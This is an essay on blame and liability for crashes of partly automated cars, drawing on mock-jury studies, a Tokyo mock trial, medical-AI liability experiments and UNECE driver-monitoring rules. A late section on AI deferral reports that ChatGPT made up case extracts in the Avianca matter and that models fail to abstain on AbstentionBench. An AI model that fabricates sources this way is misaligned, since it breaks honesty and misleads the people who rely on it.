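Everyone in the experiment read about Robyn, whose partly automated car had driven well for a long time. When a dangerous situation came up, the car signaled for Robyn to take over, but Robyn failed to, and the car crashed. About 50 people read each of five versions. In one, Robyn was paying attention. In the other four, Robyn had spent either seconds or minutes using the entertainment system or thinking about something else, such as dinner.

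Participants used 100-point scales to rate how aware Robyn was, how able to take control, and how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer each were. They rated a distracted Robyn about 31 points less aware than an attentive one, and the less aware they thought Robyn was, the less able they thought Robyn was to take over. But they did not blame Robyn less when they thought Robyn was less able. They rated a distracted Robyn about 10 points more responsible than an attentive one, and neither the length nor the cause of the distraction made a significant difference. In the statistical model, responsibility ratings for the car and its manufacturer were 55 to 65 points below the driver's, and they were no higher when Robyn was less able to act.

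With so few people per version, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but it rules out a large one. If participants thought Robyn 50 points less able to take over, they would have reduced the blame by at most about 12 points. The comparison between the two causes of distraction is less precise, and its results are consistent with a difference of up to 10 points.

Most participants explained their ratings by what they expected of a driver. They said Robyn was supposed to supervise the car and had accepted that job by buying or driving it. Some pointed to the owner's manual. The few who mentioned that people are easily distracted or slow to react blamed Robyn less. The researchers had not told participants about the research on attention, and 201 participants never or rarely drove a partly automated car. The median age was 25. The experiment therefore shows how people judge a driver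 before hearing from an expert witness.

### When the human and the machine both fail

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) varied who was driving. In one of their studies, 779 Americans read about a car that stayed on course and killed a pedestrian when it could have swerved. In some versions, the car had a single driver, human or machine. In others, it had a main driver and a second one whose job was to correct the first one's mistakes, and both failed to prevent the death. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much the human and the machine (or its maker) were each to blame and how much each caused the death.

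| Who was driving | Average score for the human | Average score for the machine or its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 75.7 | 36.3 |
| Human, with a machine supervising | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| Machine, with a human supervising | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| Machine alone | 32.6 | 75.6 |

The third row describes an assistance system such as Autopilot. A machine with a human supervisor scored 16 points lower than a machine driving alone, but a human supervising a machine scored only about 5 points lower than a human driving alone. Having both in the car helped the maker much more than it helped the human, as Elish's moral crumple zone would predict. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so they were not simply assuming that a human should have done better.

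In the published version, Awad and Levine (2020) warn that juries will be too lenient toward makers, and suggest that regulators set safety standards instead. They compare this with the years before the 1960s, when American carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries to people in their cars because people blamed the drivers.

The researchers' later studies make this worry less pressing. In the early studies, the human scored about 17 points more than the machine across the two kinds of shared car. The gap fell to about 11 points when the researchers rewrote the stories to look like newspaper articles. When they showed the articles to a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, it fell to 2.6 points, with both sides scoring above 65. These scores are not verdicts, but jurors who felt the same way might well divide the fault almost evenly. As in the earlier worked example, even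 a much smaller share of the fault could be enough to get a manufacturer to improve its design.

People are not generally lenient toward machines. When a machine wrongly overrode a human who was driving safely, the machine's blame score was 78 and the human's was 24. *The Double Standard of Ownership* cites several experiments in which people blamed self-driving cars more than they blamed humans for similar accidents. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants held a driver less responsible for a crash when an AI assistant was active, and the AI's responsibility rating rose by more than the driver's fell.

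One explanation for these mixed results is that people blame whoever broke a rule. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that people blamed both humans and machines for breaking norms, and that blaming one made them blame the other less. If so, a driver using an assistance system is easy to blame, because the driver has a duty to supervise it and can be said to have broken that duty in every crash that a watchful person could have prevented.

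### What people tell pollsters

The public sounds much tougher on carmakers in polls. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that Americans split evenly over whether the driver or the manufacturer should be responsible for a crash while self-driving features were in control. In a later survey, 66 percent said Tesla should be held responsible for accidents involving its driver assistance, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Is Deeply Unpopular, Survey Shows* (2025). Asianet Newsable reported that this survey sampled more than 8,000 people. FOX 4's *Poll* found that most Texans wanted manufacturers to bear some responsibility for such crashes.

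These answers are compatible with the experiments, because someone can think that Tesla should compensate victims and still think that a particular driver was more to blame. The pollsters did not describe a driver who had looked away, whereas a juror hears about both the company and the driver. Answers to the question about Tesla also reflected people's opinions of the company.

People whose own jobs are at stake can be just as strict. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) asked 34 people at a Japanese fire station about a future ambulance that would do all the driving. Twenty-one of them (62 percent) said the crew on board would be most responsible for a crash on an ordinary trip, and 19 said so for an emergency run. They trusted the ambulance less in an emergency, but 30 of the 34 named the same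 party for both kinds of trip.

The sample is tiny, but these people were blaming themselves or their colleagues, so they can't have been using a stranger as a scapegoat. One of them wrote that they would not use automated driving at all if the driver could be held responsible for a crash while the system was driving. We would expect this reaction if the argument against the rulings is right.

### A mock trial in Tokyo

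None of these participants heard from an expert. *The mock civil trial for a hypothetical crash caused by a vehicle* (Kitazaki, Akamatsu and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that a committee of the Society of Automotive Engineers of Japan staged at Meiji University on December 20, 2022. The committee wanted to know how a court would rule if the limits of human attention were common knowledge. Its members included human-factors researchers, lawyers, people from the car industry and ordinary drivers, and they had been studying the crash for which the Yokohama court convicted a dozing Tesla driver.

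The committee invented a driver who had used a Level 2 feature called "Auto Driving System" on an expressway for about two hours, with the speed set to 120 kilometers per hour. He felt a little sleepy but thought he could make it to his destination. His car caught up with a truck and followed it at about 80. Just before a tunnel, the truck suddenly changed lanes, and the driver saw an object in the road. With no truck to follow, his car accelerated toward the object. He braked and steered hard, and the car went out of control, ran up a slope and flipped over. He broke several bones, and an expensive vase he was carrying was smashed.

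He sued the manufacturer over a defective product and the dealer for breach of contract, claiming $268,000, half of it for the vase. He argued that the car should not have sped up toward an object, that its designers had ignored that drivers become less alert, and that nobody had properly explained its limits. The dealer had given him a document and a form to sign but had not talked him through either. He had taken "Auto" to mean that the car would avoid this kind of crash by itself.

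Two human-factors experts testified. The first said that monitoring is too undemanding to keep people alert, and that they can start to miss more after half an hour. A driver who sees the system detect cars every day may also come to believe that it detects everything. The unexpected acceleration may have set off a startle reflex, which would explain why the driver steered so violently.

The second expert said that drivers need concrete examples of what a system misses, ideally with practice in a simulator or a real car. The manufacturer had said that its driving system reacted only to vehicles but that its emergency braking helped avoid pedestrians, and a buyer could easily confuse the two systems.

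The manufacturer replied that the car had behaved normally by returning to its set speed once the lane ahead seemed clear. It also argued that the law did not require safeguards against drowsiness and that the driver should have rested when he noticed he was sleepy. The dealer said it had given him the important information in writing and that he had not asked for more.

The court found no design defect, since the car met the legal safety standards and violated no official or industry guideline. But it held that the manufacturer's instructions and warnings were defective and that the dealer had failed in its duty to explain the system. It held the driver 60 percent responsible and the manufacturer and dealer together 40 percent. They had to pay him $107,000, though in most American states he would have collected nothing.

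### Why the experts changed so little

The first expert had explained how people behave when they supervise a machine. The court accepted this and called the loss of alertness an obvious phenomenon. But it was deciding what a Level 2 driver owed to others and to himself, and it held that the loss of alertness did not reduce that duty.

The evidence could not prove a design defect either, because the court compared the car with existing rules, which did not require driver monitoring. An expert on attention can testify that a design encourages lapses, but not that the rules prohibit it. The testimony would have been more useful under Florida's risk-utility test, where the driver could have combined it with evidence that a safer design was available.

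The expert's evidence could also count against the driver. If everybody knows that monitoring makes people drowsy, he should have known it too. He had also noticed that he was sleepy and kept going. A driver who felt wide awake until the truck moved would have been a better test of the evidence.

The court's least convincing finding is that the driver could easily have seen and avoided the object if he had been watching the road. The truck was in front of him until the last moment, as the lead car was on Volvo's test track, where some drivers who were watching the road still crashed. The published reasons also do not discuss the startle reflex, although the driver lost control only after seeing the object.

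The second expert was more persuasive. The court agreed that drivers cannot be expected to learn a system's limits from a manual, and that warnings, explanations or practice with typical situations could have prepared this driver. It based the defendants' entire 40 percent share on that finding.

This was one staged trial, and the committee did not repeat it without the experts, so nobody can tell exactly how much difference they made. Afterward the committee recommended a guideline on designing Level 2 cars to reduce the risks from limited human attention. If Japan adopts one, a court that judges designs against existing guidelines will have a better reason to call a car like this defective.

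### Doctors who disagree with the machine

The drivers in these studies relied too much on a machine. Doctors can also be faulted for relying on one too little, and researchers have tested how potential jurors judge both mistakes.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer told 2,000 American adults about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large, and her doctor accepted or rejected the advice. She came to harm in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, so a higher score means less blame.

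Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new groups of Americans and Germans. They included German doctors because Germany has no juries in these cases and its judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| Advice and decision | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
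|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

The patient got the standard dose in both the first and last rows. Americans in 2020 still rated the doctor 1.2 points lower if the AI had advised a different dose, but by 2023 the difference was only 0.4. When the advice was unusual, the later groups thought accepting it was about as reasonable as rejecting it.

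Tobia and colleagues point out that the AI was wrong in both versions in which the doctor accepted its advice. Participants were therefore at least as forgiving of doctors who trusted a mistaken AI as of those who overruled a correct one, and often more so. But they read only one invented case and heard no expert testimony. In 2020 about a third of them failed comprehension questions, but including their answers did not change the results.

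Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed something on a scan. For a missed brain bleed, a little over 56 percent sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI. That share fell to 50 percent when an AI system had also missed the bleed and rose to nearly 75 percent when the AI had found it.

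Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong when it reported that a scan was clear. Among those who read that both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, this information reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Learning about a machine's limits can evidently change people's minds. Participants in the Dutch experiment received no comparable information about drivers' limits.

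Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that the same research group then tested whether a radiologist could reduce the blame by working differently. In the case shown to 282 mock jurors, the AI flagged a scan as abnormal, but the radiologist wrongly saw no bleed. Nearly 75 percent found a breach of duty if the radiologist had looked at the scan only after the AI flagged it, compared with 53 percent if the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The mistake and the injury were identical, but the earlier reading showed that the radiologist had made an independent effort. Drivers usually can't prove in a similar way that they were watching the road.

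A doctor who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to agree with the machine. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, thinks this pressure discourages radiologists from overruling AI and causes patients unnecessary tests and worry. This pressure is the opposite of the message courts give drivers, and it could encourage automation bias. If real juries behave like these volunteers, the finding also contradicts the claim that the law treats trusting a machine as an offense.

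Drivers can also be blamed for trusting a machine too little. In the study of shared-control cars, a human who wrongly overrode a machine that was driving safely scored 83 for blame, compared with 70 for one who failed to correct a machine's mistake.

Better evidence about doctors may come from negligence claims. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body handling these claims for England's health service has received its first ones in which AI may have played a part.

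### Is it a mistake to blame the driver?

The Dutch researchers think people should be responsible for an outcome only as far as they could control it. If using automation makes drivers less able to take over, some of the responsibility should move to the maker. They call the difference between the blame drivers get and the control they have a "culpability gap." *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) also warns that observers "might wrongly blame" drivers, and calls for objective ways to assign responsibility.

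We do not normally excuse people just because they were unable to act at the crucial moment. We blame a driver more, for example, if he braked late because he was drunk. Participants blamed Robyn, who had agreed to supervise the car, for a similar reason. They knew that Robyn had become less able to take over, but thought it was Robyn's job to prevent that.

This reasoning assumes that drivers know what they are agreeing to. Drinkers know what alcohol does, but people who buy an assistance system may not know that supervising it will make them less attentive, and they would not learn this from an instruction to stay alert. In the poll that Insurance Journal reported, 24 percent of Americans thought they could already buy a car designed to let them take their eyes off the road. A driver's agreement to supervise the system is a good reason to blame them for playing with the entertainment system,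 but a much weaker reason to blame them if their mind wandered without their noticing.

Participants did not make that distinction. They may have disagreed with it or missed it, since they gave similar reasons in both cases and the researchers were unsure whether participants had noticed the difference.

Some of the blame does look like a mistake, because the person in a fully automated car has not agreed to supervise anything. That person still received a blame score of 33 out of 100 in the study of shared cars. In *Blame of crash causation across varying levels of vehicle automation* (2019), 37.4 percent of students blamed the driver of a fully automated car.

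People do blame a human less when they can see that the human had little control. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 participants read about legal decisions that a human made with AI's help. They rated the human's responsibility at 5.6 out of 7 when the AI did little and at 3.9 when it did a lot and the human had less authority. Robyn still had a steering wheel, so people may have found it harder to believe that Robyn could do nothing.

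Researchers could find out more by explaining the research on attention to half of their participants before asking them about Robyn. If those participants blamed the driver less, the others probably blamed the driver more because they didn't know about that research. The mock court heard the research and still put most of the responsibility on the driver, but it was applying a rule that made him responsible however hard the task was, and he had known that he was sleepy.

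## Systems that say when attention is needed

In the Dutch experiment, Robyn's car signaled for Robyn to take over before it crashed. The driver of a Level 2 car has to act without such a request. Level 2 cars do give reminders, which people easily confuse with takeover requests. A reminder comes from driver monitoring and means that the driver seems inattentive, regardless of what is happening on the road. A takeover request means that a human must take over now, whether or not they were paying attention.

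One premise of the argument against the rulings is that users have to watch a reliable machine closely enough to catch its rare failures. If a machine could dependably signal when it needs attention, nobody would have to watch it all the time.

### Checking whether the driver is attentive

The simplest driver monitors use a torque sensor, which detects the slight turning force of a hand on the steering wheel. If the sensor detects no force for some time, the car shows a reminder. The sensor cannot measure where the driver is looking, and some drivers fool it by hanging a weight on the wheel. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes and head can catch someone who reads a phone with one hand on the wheel.

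Much of the world, though not the United States or Canada, follows vehicle rules that governments negotiate at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Its older rule for assistance systems, Regulation 79, requires them to monitor only the driver's hands. Mütze (2024), in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, points out that a car can comply even if it lets the driver go a minute without holding the wheel, in which time it travels two kilometers at 120 kilometers per hour.

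UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which took effect that September, added a check on the driver's eyes. Its introduction accepts Bainbridge's point that people supervise a machine less as it gets better. It also acknowledges that monitoring cannot directly assess whether a driver's mind is on the road.

A revised version, which the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) published in September 2025, sets these limits for a driver who looks away at more than 10 kilometers per hour:

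| Latest time after the driver looks away | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more forcefully, with sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | Instruct the driver to take over the steering at once |
| 18 seconds | Start responding as if the driver were unavailable, which ends in a stop |

A driver who lets go of the wheel gets a reminder within five seconds, or ten if the camera confirms that they are watching the road. The revised version also allows hands-free driving on highways at up to 130 kilometers per hour. In that mode, the first request to look at the road must come sooner at higher speeds, and at 130 kilometers per hour it must come after 3.5 seconds. A driver who ignored every warning could still travel almost 600 meters before the car began its final response.

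Several provisions deal with drivers who try to get around the monitor. A tap on the wheel should not count as holding it. If a driver glances up after a request but soon looks away again for a second, the car immediately issues another request. In hands-free mode, the car must react if the driver's gaze has not moved for a long time, since someone who stares straight ahead may not be taking anything in.

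Under Regulation 171 as amended, a driver who keeps ignoring warnings is locked out of the system for at least 30 minutes. George McGee cleared many of his 23 strikeouts by shifting into park and back into drive, but apparently that would not have shortened this lockout. The original version of the regulation was much weaker. It required a lockout only after the car had responded to an unavailable driver more than once in the same trip.

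Mütze, who works for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, thinks five seconds is far too long. He cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances longer than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. He would prefer a two-second limit, or failing that 3.5 seconds. The limit in the revised rule drops to 3.5 seconds only for hands-free driving at top speed. A shorter limit would catch more dangerous glances, but it would also produce more reminders for drivers who were checking something harmless. Drivers may stop taking reminders seriously if they are frequent.

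Drivers also cannot tell which rule their car meets. DVR notes that carmakers can still get approval under Regulation 79 and that the dashboard icons look the same. Two drivers could therefore see the same symbol even though one car monitors its driver's eyes and the other monitors only its driver's hands.

Governments adopted another version of Regulation 171 in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky* (2026) reports that this version lets cars start maneuvers such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, including on city streets if the driver's hands are on the wheel. ETSC objects that the driver remains responsible for everything while doing less and less.

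Some governments had doubts too. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) reports that China asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to fix safety problems, which did not answer China's question. Norway welcomed the better driver monitoring but worried that assistance systems were becoming too much like automated driving.

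### How drivers adapt to reminders

Drivers learn what a monitor measures. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study in which 14 people who had never used partial automation each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car monitored them only through a torque sensor. In just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, they triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles.

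Nearly all the warnings ended at the first stage, usually because the driver nudged the wheel within about three seconds. Only 72 escalated, and 16 of those led to a lockout. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage reminders became 26 percent more frequent per mile, while escalations fell by 64 percent. These drivers looked away, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often in the seconds around each reminder, and they let go of the wheel sooner once the reminder stopped. The fall in escalations therefore did not show that they had become more careful.

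The attention reminders changed drivers' behavior, which can't be said of most of the penalties in the criminal cases. But drivers learned to nudge the wheel. IIHS president David Harkey said that drivers who learn that attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do exactly that.

The second study gave each of 29 volunteers a Volvo S90 with a system called Pilot Assist for four weeks. The researchers split them into three groups by software version. Each group as a whole ate, groomed or used electronics more often with the system on than when driving unaided. Two of the groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third, which had the newest software, was distracted more than 30 percent of the time from the start, but the researchers had also begun to recruit people who drove a lot on highways, so this is not good evidence against the software.

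IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier study of the same system, which found that a month of use more than doubled the chance that a driver would seem disengaged. By then, drivers were also over 12 times as likely to let go of the wheel completely as when driving manually.

These samples are small, and none of the studies measured crashes. Many short lapses may be safer than a few long ones. The cars were also old, and a camera would have caught much of what the torque sensor missed. Still, nearly all of the 14 entries in IIHS's ratings of the industry's safeguards scored poor, according to Motor1's *IIHS*. In the Miami case, the plaintiffs used weak monitoring of this kind as evidence of a design defect.

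A camera makes cheating harder, but one that checked only drivers' eyes would not have helped much on Volvo's test track, where some drivers hit an object while looking straight at it.

### Asking for a human

Under conditional automation (Level 3), the driver may do something else, but the car must alert the driver when it needs help. The main UN rule for Level 3 cars, Regulation 157, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that have a barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. These systems may drive at up to 130 kilometers per hour, but above 60 the car must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safe place to stop.

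Under UNECE's text of the regulation, if the car can plan for an event, such as the end of a divided highway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before that point even if nobody responds. For an unexpected event, the request must come as soon as the car detects it.

The request starts with a light and a sound or vibration, and any film on the car's own screen stops at once. Within four seconds the request must intensify, and if the car is moving it must include something the driver can feel, such as vibration. If the driver does nothing, the car begins to stop, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. At 130 kilometers per hour the car covers about 360 meters in those ten seconds, and braking at the regulation's usual limit adds about 160 more. To stop before the end of a highway, a car at that speed would therefore need to issue the request at least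 half a kilometer ahead.

The car keeps driving during those ten seconds, and it must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed it is allowed to drive. The system is supposed to detect a parked fire truck without relying on the driver. If the system or the car fails severely, however, the car may start to stop immediately.

At this level, driver monitoring checks whether the driver could take over, rather than whether they are watching the road. The car must detect at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the previous 30 seconds. If it can't, it gives a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must request a takeover. It also requests one if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt.

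Regulation 157 requires safeguards during the handover that McGee's car lacked when Autopilot switched itself off just before the impact. A driver who takes the wheel after a takeover request does not get control until the car confirms that they are attentive. The car also may not switch from automated driving to ordinary lane-keeping when the driver takes over, which should prevent some of the confusion NHTSA found among drivers who had apparently switched off Autopilot's steering by accident.

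In June 2026, the same UN forum went further and approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

### How quickly and how well people take over

People respond at very different speeds, so ten seconds may be less generous than it seems. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. On average, people took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request included a sound or vibration. They were slower if they were holding a device or doing something that occupied their eyes. Age made no consistent difference.

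These averages are hard to use because they depend on urgency. According to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, people who have more time generally take longer. An average may therefore be short because the scenario was frightening, not because drivers were ready, or long only because nobody saw a reason to hurry.

Average response times also hide the drivers most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020) stress in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the means they analyzed, and that collisions come from these outliers. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer average also had a wider spread. As an invented example, suppose drivers watching the road take 3 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 1, and drivers holding a tablet take 6 with a standard deviation of 2. If the times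 followed a bell curve, practically none of the first group would need more than 10 seconds, but about one in 44 of the tablet users would. Real response times usually have a longer tail than a bell curve, so the true share would probably be higher.

A driver who takes over quickly may also drive badly. The 129-study analysis measured takeover time but not the quality of the driving that followed. In 2013 Christian Gold and colleagues gave people in a simulator either five or seven seconds to deal with an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner but generally drove worse. Similarly, the driver in the Tokyo mock trial reacted to the object but steered so hard that the car flipped over.

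A takeover request works best when the car can predict an event and issue the request early. In a sudden event, the car has to handle the first few seconds itself, which is why Regulation 157 requires it to keep driving after issuing a request.

### Why most alarms about rare failures are false

An assistance system could in principle use the same idea and sound an alarm whenever it was about to fail. But its failures are rare, and even a very good detector of rare events produces mostly false alarms.

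Suppose a detector checks the situation 10 million times, and that 100 of those moments are dangerous. The detector catches 99 percent of the dangerous moments and wrongly sounds in only 0.1 percent of the safe ones. It will raise 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only 1 percent of its alarms are true. In general, if p is the share of moments that are dangerous, and H and F are the detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate, then

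share of alarms that are true = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

When p is tiny, the result depends mostly on how F compares with p. To make about half of the alarms true, the designers would have to get the false-alarm rate down to one in 100,000, the same as the rate of danger. They can usually do that by making the detector less sensitive, but then it misses more. A stricter version might look like this:

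| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Dangers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99 | 10,000 | 1% | 1 |
| Strict | 80 | 100 | 44% | 20 |

As a car gets safer, a larger share of its alarms are false. If only 10 of the 10 million moments were dangerous, the sensitive detector would raise about 10 true alarms and still raise 10,000 false ones, so a driver would hear about a thousand false alarms for each real one.

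In an experiment that James Bliss and colleagues published in 1995, most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. Someone who did that with the sensitive detector would ignore 99 alarms out of 100. The Tesla drivers in the IIHS study often got false alarms. In about half of their warnings, they had at least one hand on the wheel but were not turning it enough for the sensor. Some may have been looking at their phones, but they were already following the instruction in the message.

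Researchers call responding to an alarm "compliance" and relaxing while there is no alarm "reliance". Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley found in 2007 that a system with many false alarms reduced both, while one that missed events mainly reduced reliance. A driver who stops believing the alarms may start watching the road again, which would be good, or may get annoyed and switch them off.

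The base-rate problem is much less serious for planned takeover requests. The end of a divided highway, for example, is on the map, so takeover requests there will be correct nearly every time.

### Failures that nobody announces

A system cannot warn of a failure it does not detect. A car that fails to recognize a trailer will not brake for it or warn the driver to brake. The alarm often depends on the same cameras and software as the driving, so the two tend to fail together. In the Swiss crash, the collision warning sounded only on impact. NHTSA's inquiry into how Full Self-Driving performs in fog and glare concerns the same weakness.

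In hands-free mode under Regulation 171, the car must prompt the driver to put their hands on the wheel at least five seconds before it reaches a limit it has detected. If it detects the limit later than that, it must generally alert the driver to take over the steering at once, and the manufacturer must show the approval authority that drivers can cope. These requirements don't help when the car never detects the limit. Regulation 157 is stricter as written, since it requires the car to recognize every situation in which it needs to hand over control, but nobody can test a car in every situation.

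Silence is still good evidence of safety most of the time. With the strict detector in the example, only 20 of almost 10 million silent moments are dangerous, or one in 500,000. A driver who relaxes because the car is quiet is reasonably relying on long experience, but will be wrong when a danger comes without a warning. That seems to be what happened to many of the people who crashed on Volvo's test track.

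Whether a warning system helps depends on how many failures it warns of. Suppose a car has 100 dangerous failures, and drivers who are told to supervise it at all times catch 70 of them, leaving 30 crashes. The maker then adds an alarm, and drivers begin to wait for it. They now catch 95 percent of the failures that trigger the alarm but only 10 percent of the rest.

| Failures announced | Crashes after an alarm | Crashes without one | Total crashes |
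|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm system | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 60 of 100 | 3 | 36 | 39 |
| 80 of 100 | 4 | 18 | 22 |

With these invented numbers, an alarm that warns of 60 failures makes the car more dangerous than it was with no alarm, even though each warning is useful. The alarm has to warn of about 71 failures for the car to be as safe as it was without one. A maker whose alarm cannot do that should probably not encourage drivers to rely on it.

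Makers have several ways to make the absence of an alert more trustworthy without asking drivers to watch more closely. A second type of sensor, such as radar, may detect what a camera misses. Regulation 157 requires the car to check itself continuously, for instance by confirming that, since it started, it has detected at least one object as far away as the maker says it can. A maker can also limit the system to roads where surprises are rare, as General Motors did with Super Cruise.

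### AI that defers or asks

Other kinds of AI can also hand difficult cases to a person, which computer scientists call deferral. For example, a system that reads medical scans can report on the clear ones and pass the doubtful ones to a radiologist.

Let q be the probability that the system's answer is right and h the probability that the human's would be. Let L be the cost of a wrong answer and c the cost of the human's time. If the system answers, the expected cost is (1 − q)L. If it defers, the cost is c + (1 − h)L. It should defer when answering costs more, which works out to

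h − q > c / L

The system should defer to a human when the human's advantage in accuracy is worth more than the human's time. Suppose a wrong reading costs $10,000, a radiologist's reading costs $100, and the radiologist is right 97 percent of the time. The system should then defer whenever its own chance of being right is below 96 percent.

The rule requires the human's accuracy on the specific case, which may be lower than average because scans that are hard for the machine are often hard for people too. It also requires an accurate estimate of q. If the system estimates a 98 percent chance of being right when the true chance is 90 percent, it will answer by itself, at an expected cost of $1,000 instead of $400 for deferring. Like the car, it fails to detect that it should hand over the case.

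Deferral works better in a hospital than on a highway because a scan can wait until someone has time to look at it, and the radiologist who receives it knows that it needs a real decision. Disease is also more common among the doubtful scans than among all scans, and people catch a larger share of signals when signals are common. But the radiologist may read fewer ordinary scans and get out of practice, as Bainbridge warned about operators.

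Language models have not been good at recognizing when to decline to answer. When lawyers suing Avianca needed copies of cases that did not exist, ChatGPT made up extracts, although the right response was that it could not find them. In 2025 Polina Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 leading models with *AbstentionBench*, a collection of 20 sets of questions. Many of the questions had no known answer, rested on a false premise or left out essential information. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer than smaller ones. Models trained to reason step by step were worse at it than similar models without that training, by 24 percent on average, even in mathematics and science. Careful instructions helped but did not solve the problem.

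AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, must repeatedly choose whether to ask for the user's attention. An agent writing software can ask which of two designs the user wants, or guess and spend an hour building the wrong one. A question before an irreversible step, such as deleting a database, takes little of the user's time. But if an agent asks permission for everything, its requests become like the sensitive detector's alarms, and users will approve them without reading them.

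*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, reports that on the most complex tasks, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. This resembles the way drivers relaxed over a month with Autopilot, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new users did, so they may have moved from checking every step to stepping in when something looked wrong. Software developers can do that because they can usually read what the agent did and reverse it.

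The figures measure how often the agent asked questions. An agent could score well on that measure and still guess on the tasks where it should have stopped to ask. To test whether an agent asks at the right times, researchers could give it pairs of tasks that differ only in whether a crucial detail is missing, then count its needless questions and wrong guesses.

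## Statutes that divide duties between user, system and maker

In the 2016 Swiss crash, the collision warning sounded only on impact, and the court held that the driver should have been watching the road anyway. Germany, Switzerland and Britain have since adopted laws that let users of more capable cars, those with conditional automation (Level 3), stop watching the road until the car signals them to take over. Courts therefore no longer have to work out from ordinary driving rules how far these users may rely on the automation.

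One scenario shows how these statutes differ. A car is driving itself along a highway at 90 kilometers per hour while its user reads. The car fails to detect a mattress lying in the lane and makes no takeover request, then hits the mattress and swerves into a motorcyclist. The user would be guilty under the rule the Swiss court applied, which forbids drivers to look away even for a few seconds.

### Germany

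Germany's parliament added sections 1a and 1b to the Road Traffic Act, effective June 21, 2017. Section 1b, as printed in Haufe's *§§ 1 - 6g I. Verkehrsvorschriften*, allows drivers to turn away from the traffic and from controlling the car while the system drives. They must stay alert enough to take over without delay whenever the system asks and whenever they recognize, or must recognize "because of obvious circumstances," that the conditions for using the system no longer exist.

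In return, Section 1a requires makers to build a system that can obey traffic law, recognize when a human has to drive and alert the driver early enough to take over. The maker must also make a binding declaration that the car meets these requirements. The person who switches the system on is still legally the driver, but a driver who reads while it is on is relying on the maker's formal promise.

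The German government's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021) explains that the rules on automated driving were meant to let drivers who met the conditions turn away without risking an accusation of negligence. "Without delay" means without culpable hesitation, which a court has to judge case by case.

The reader in the scenario was therefore entitled to read. Whether they are at fault depends on whether the mattress was an "obvious circumstance." The German text does not specify whether the need to take over has to be obvious to someone watching the road or to someone who has lawfully looked away. The second interpretation makes more sense, because the permission to look away would be of little use under the first. A person looking at a page would have no sign of the mattress.

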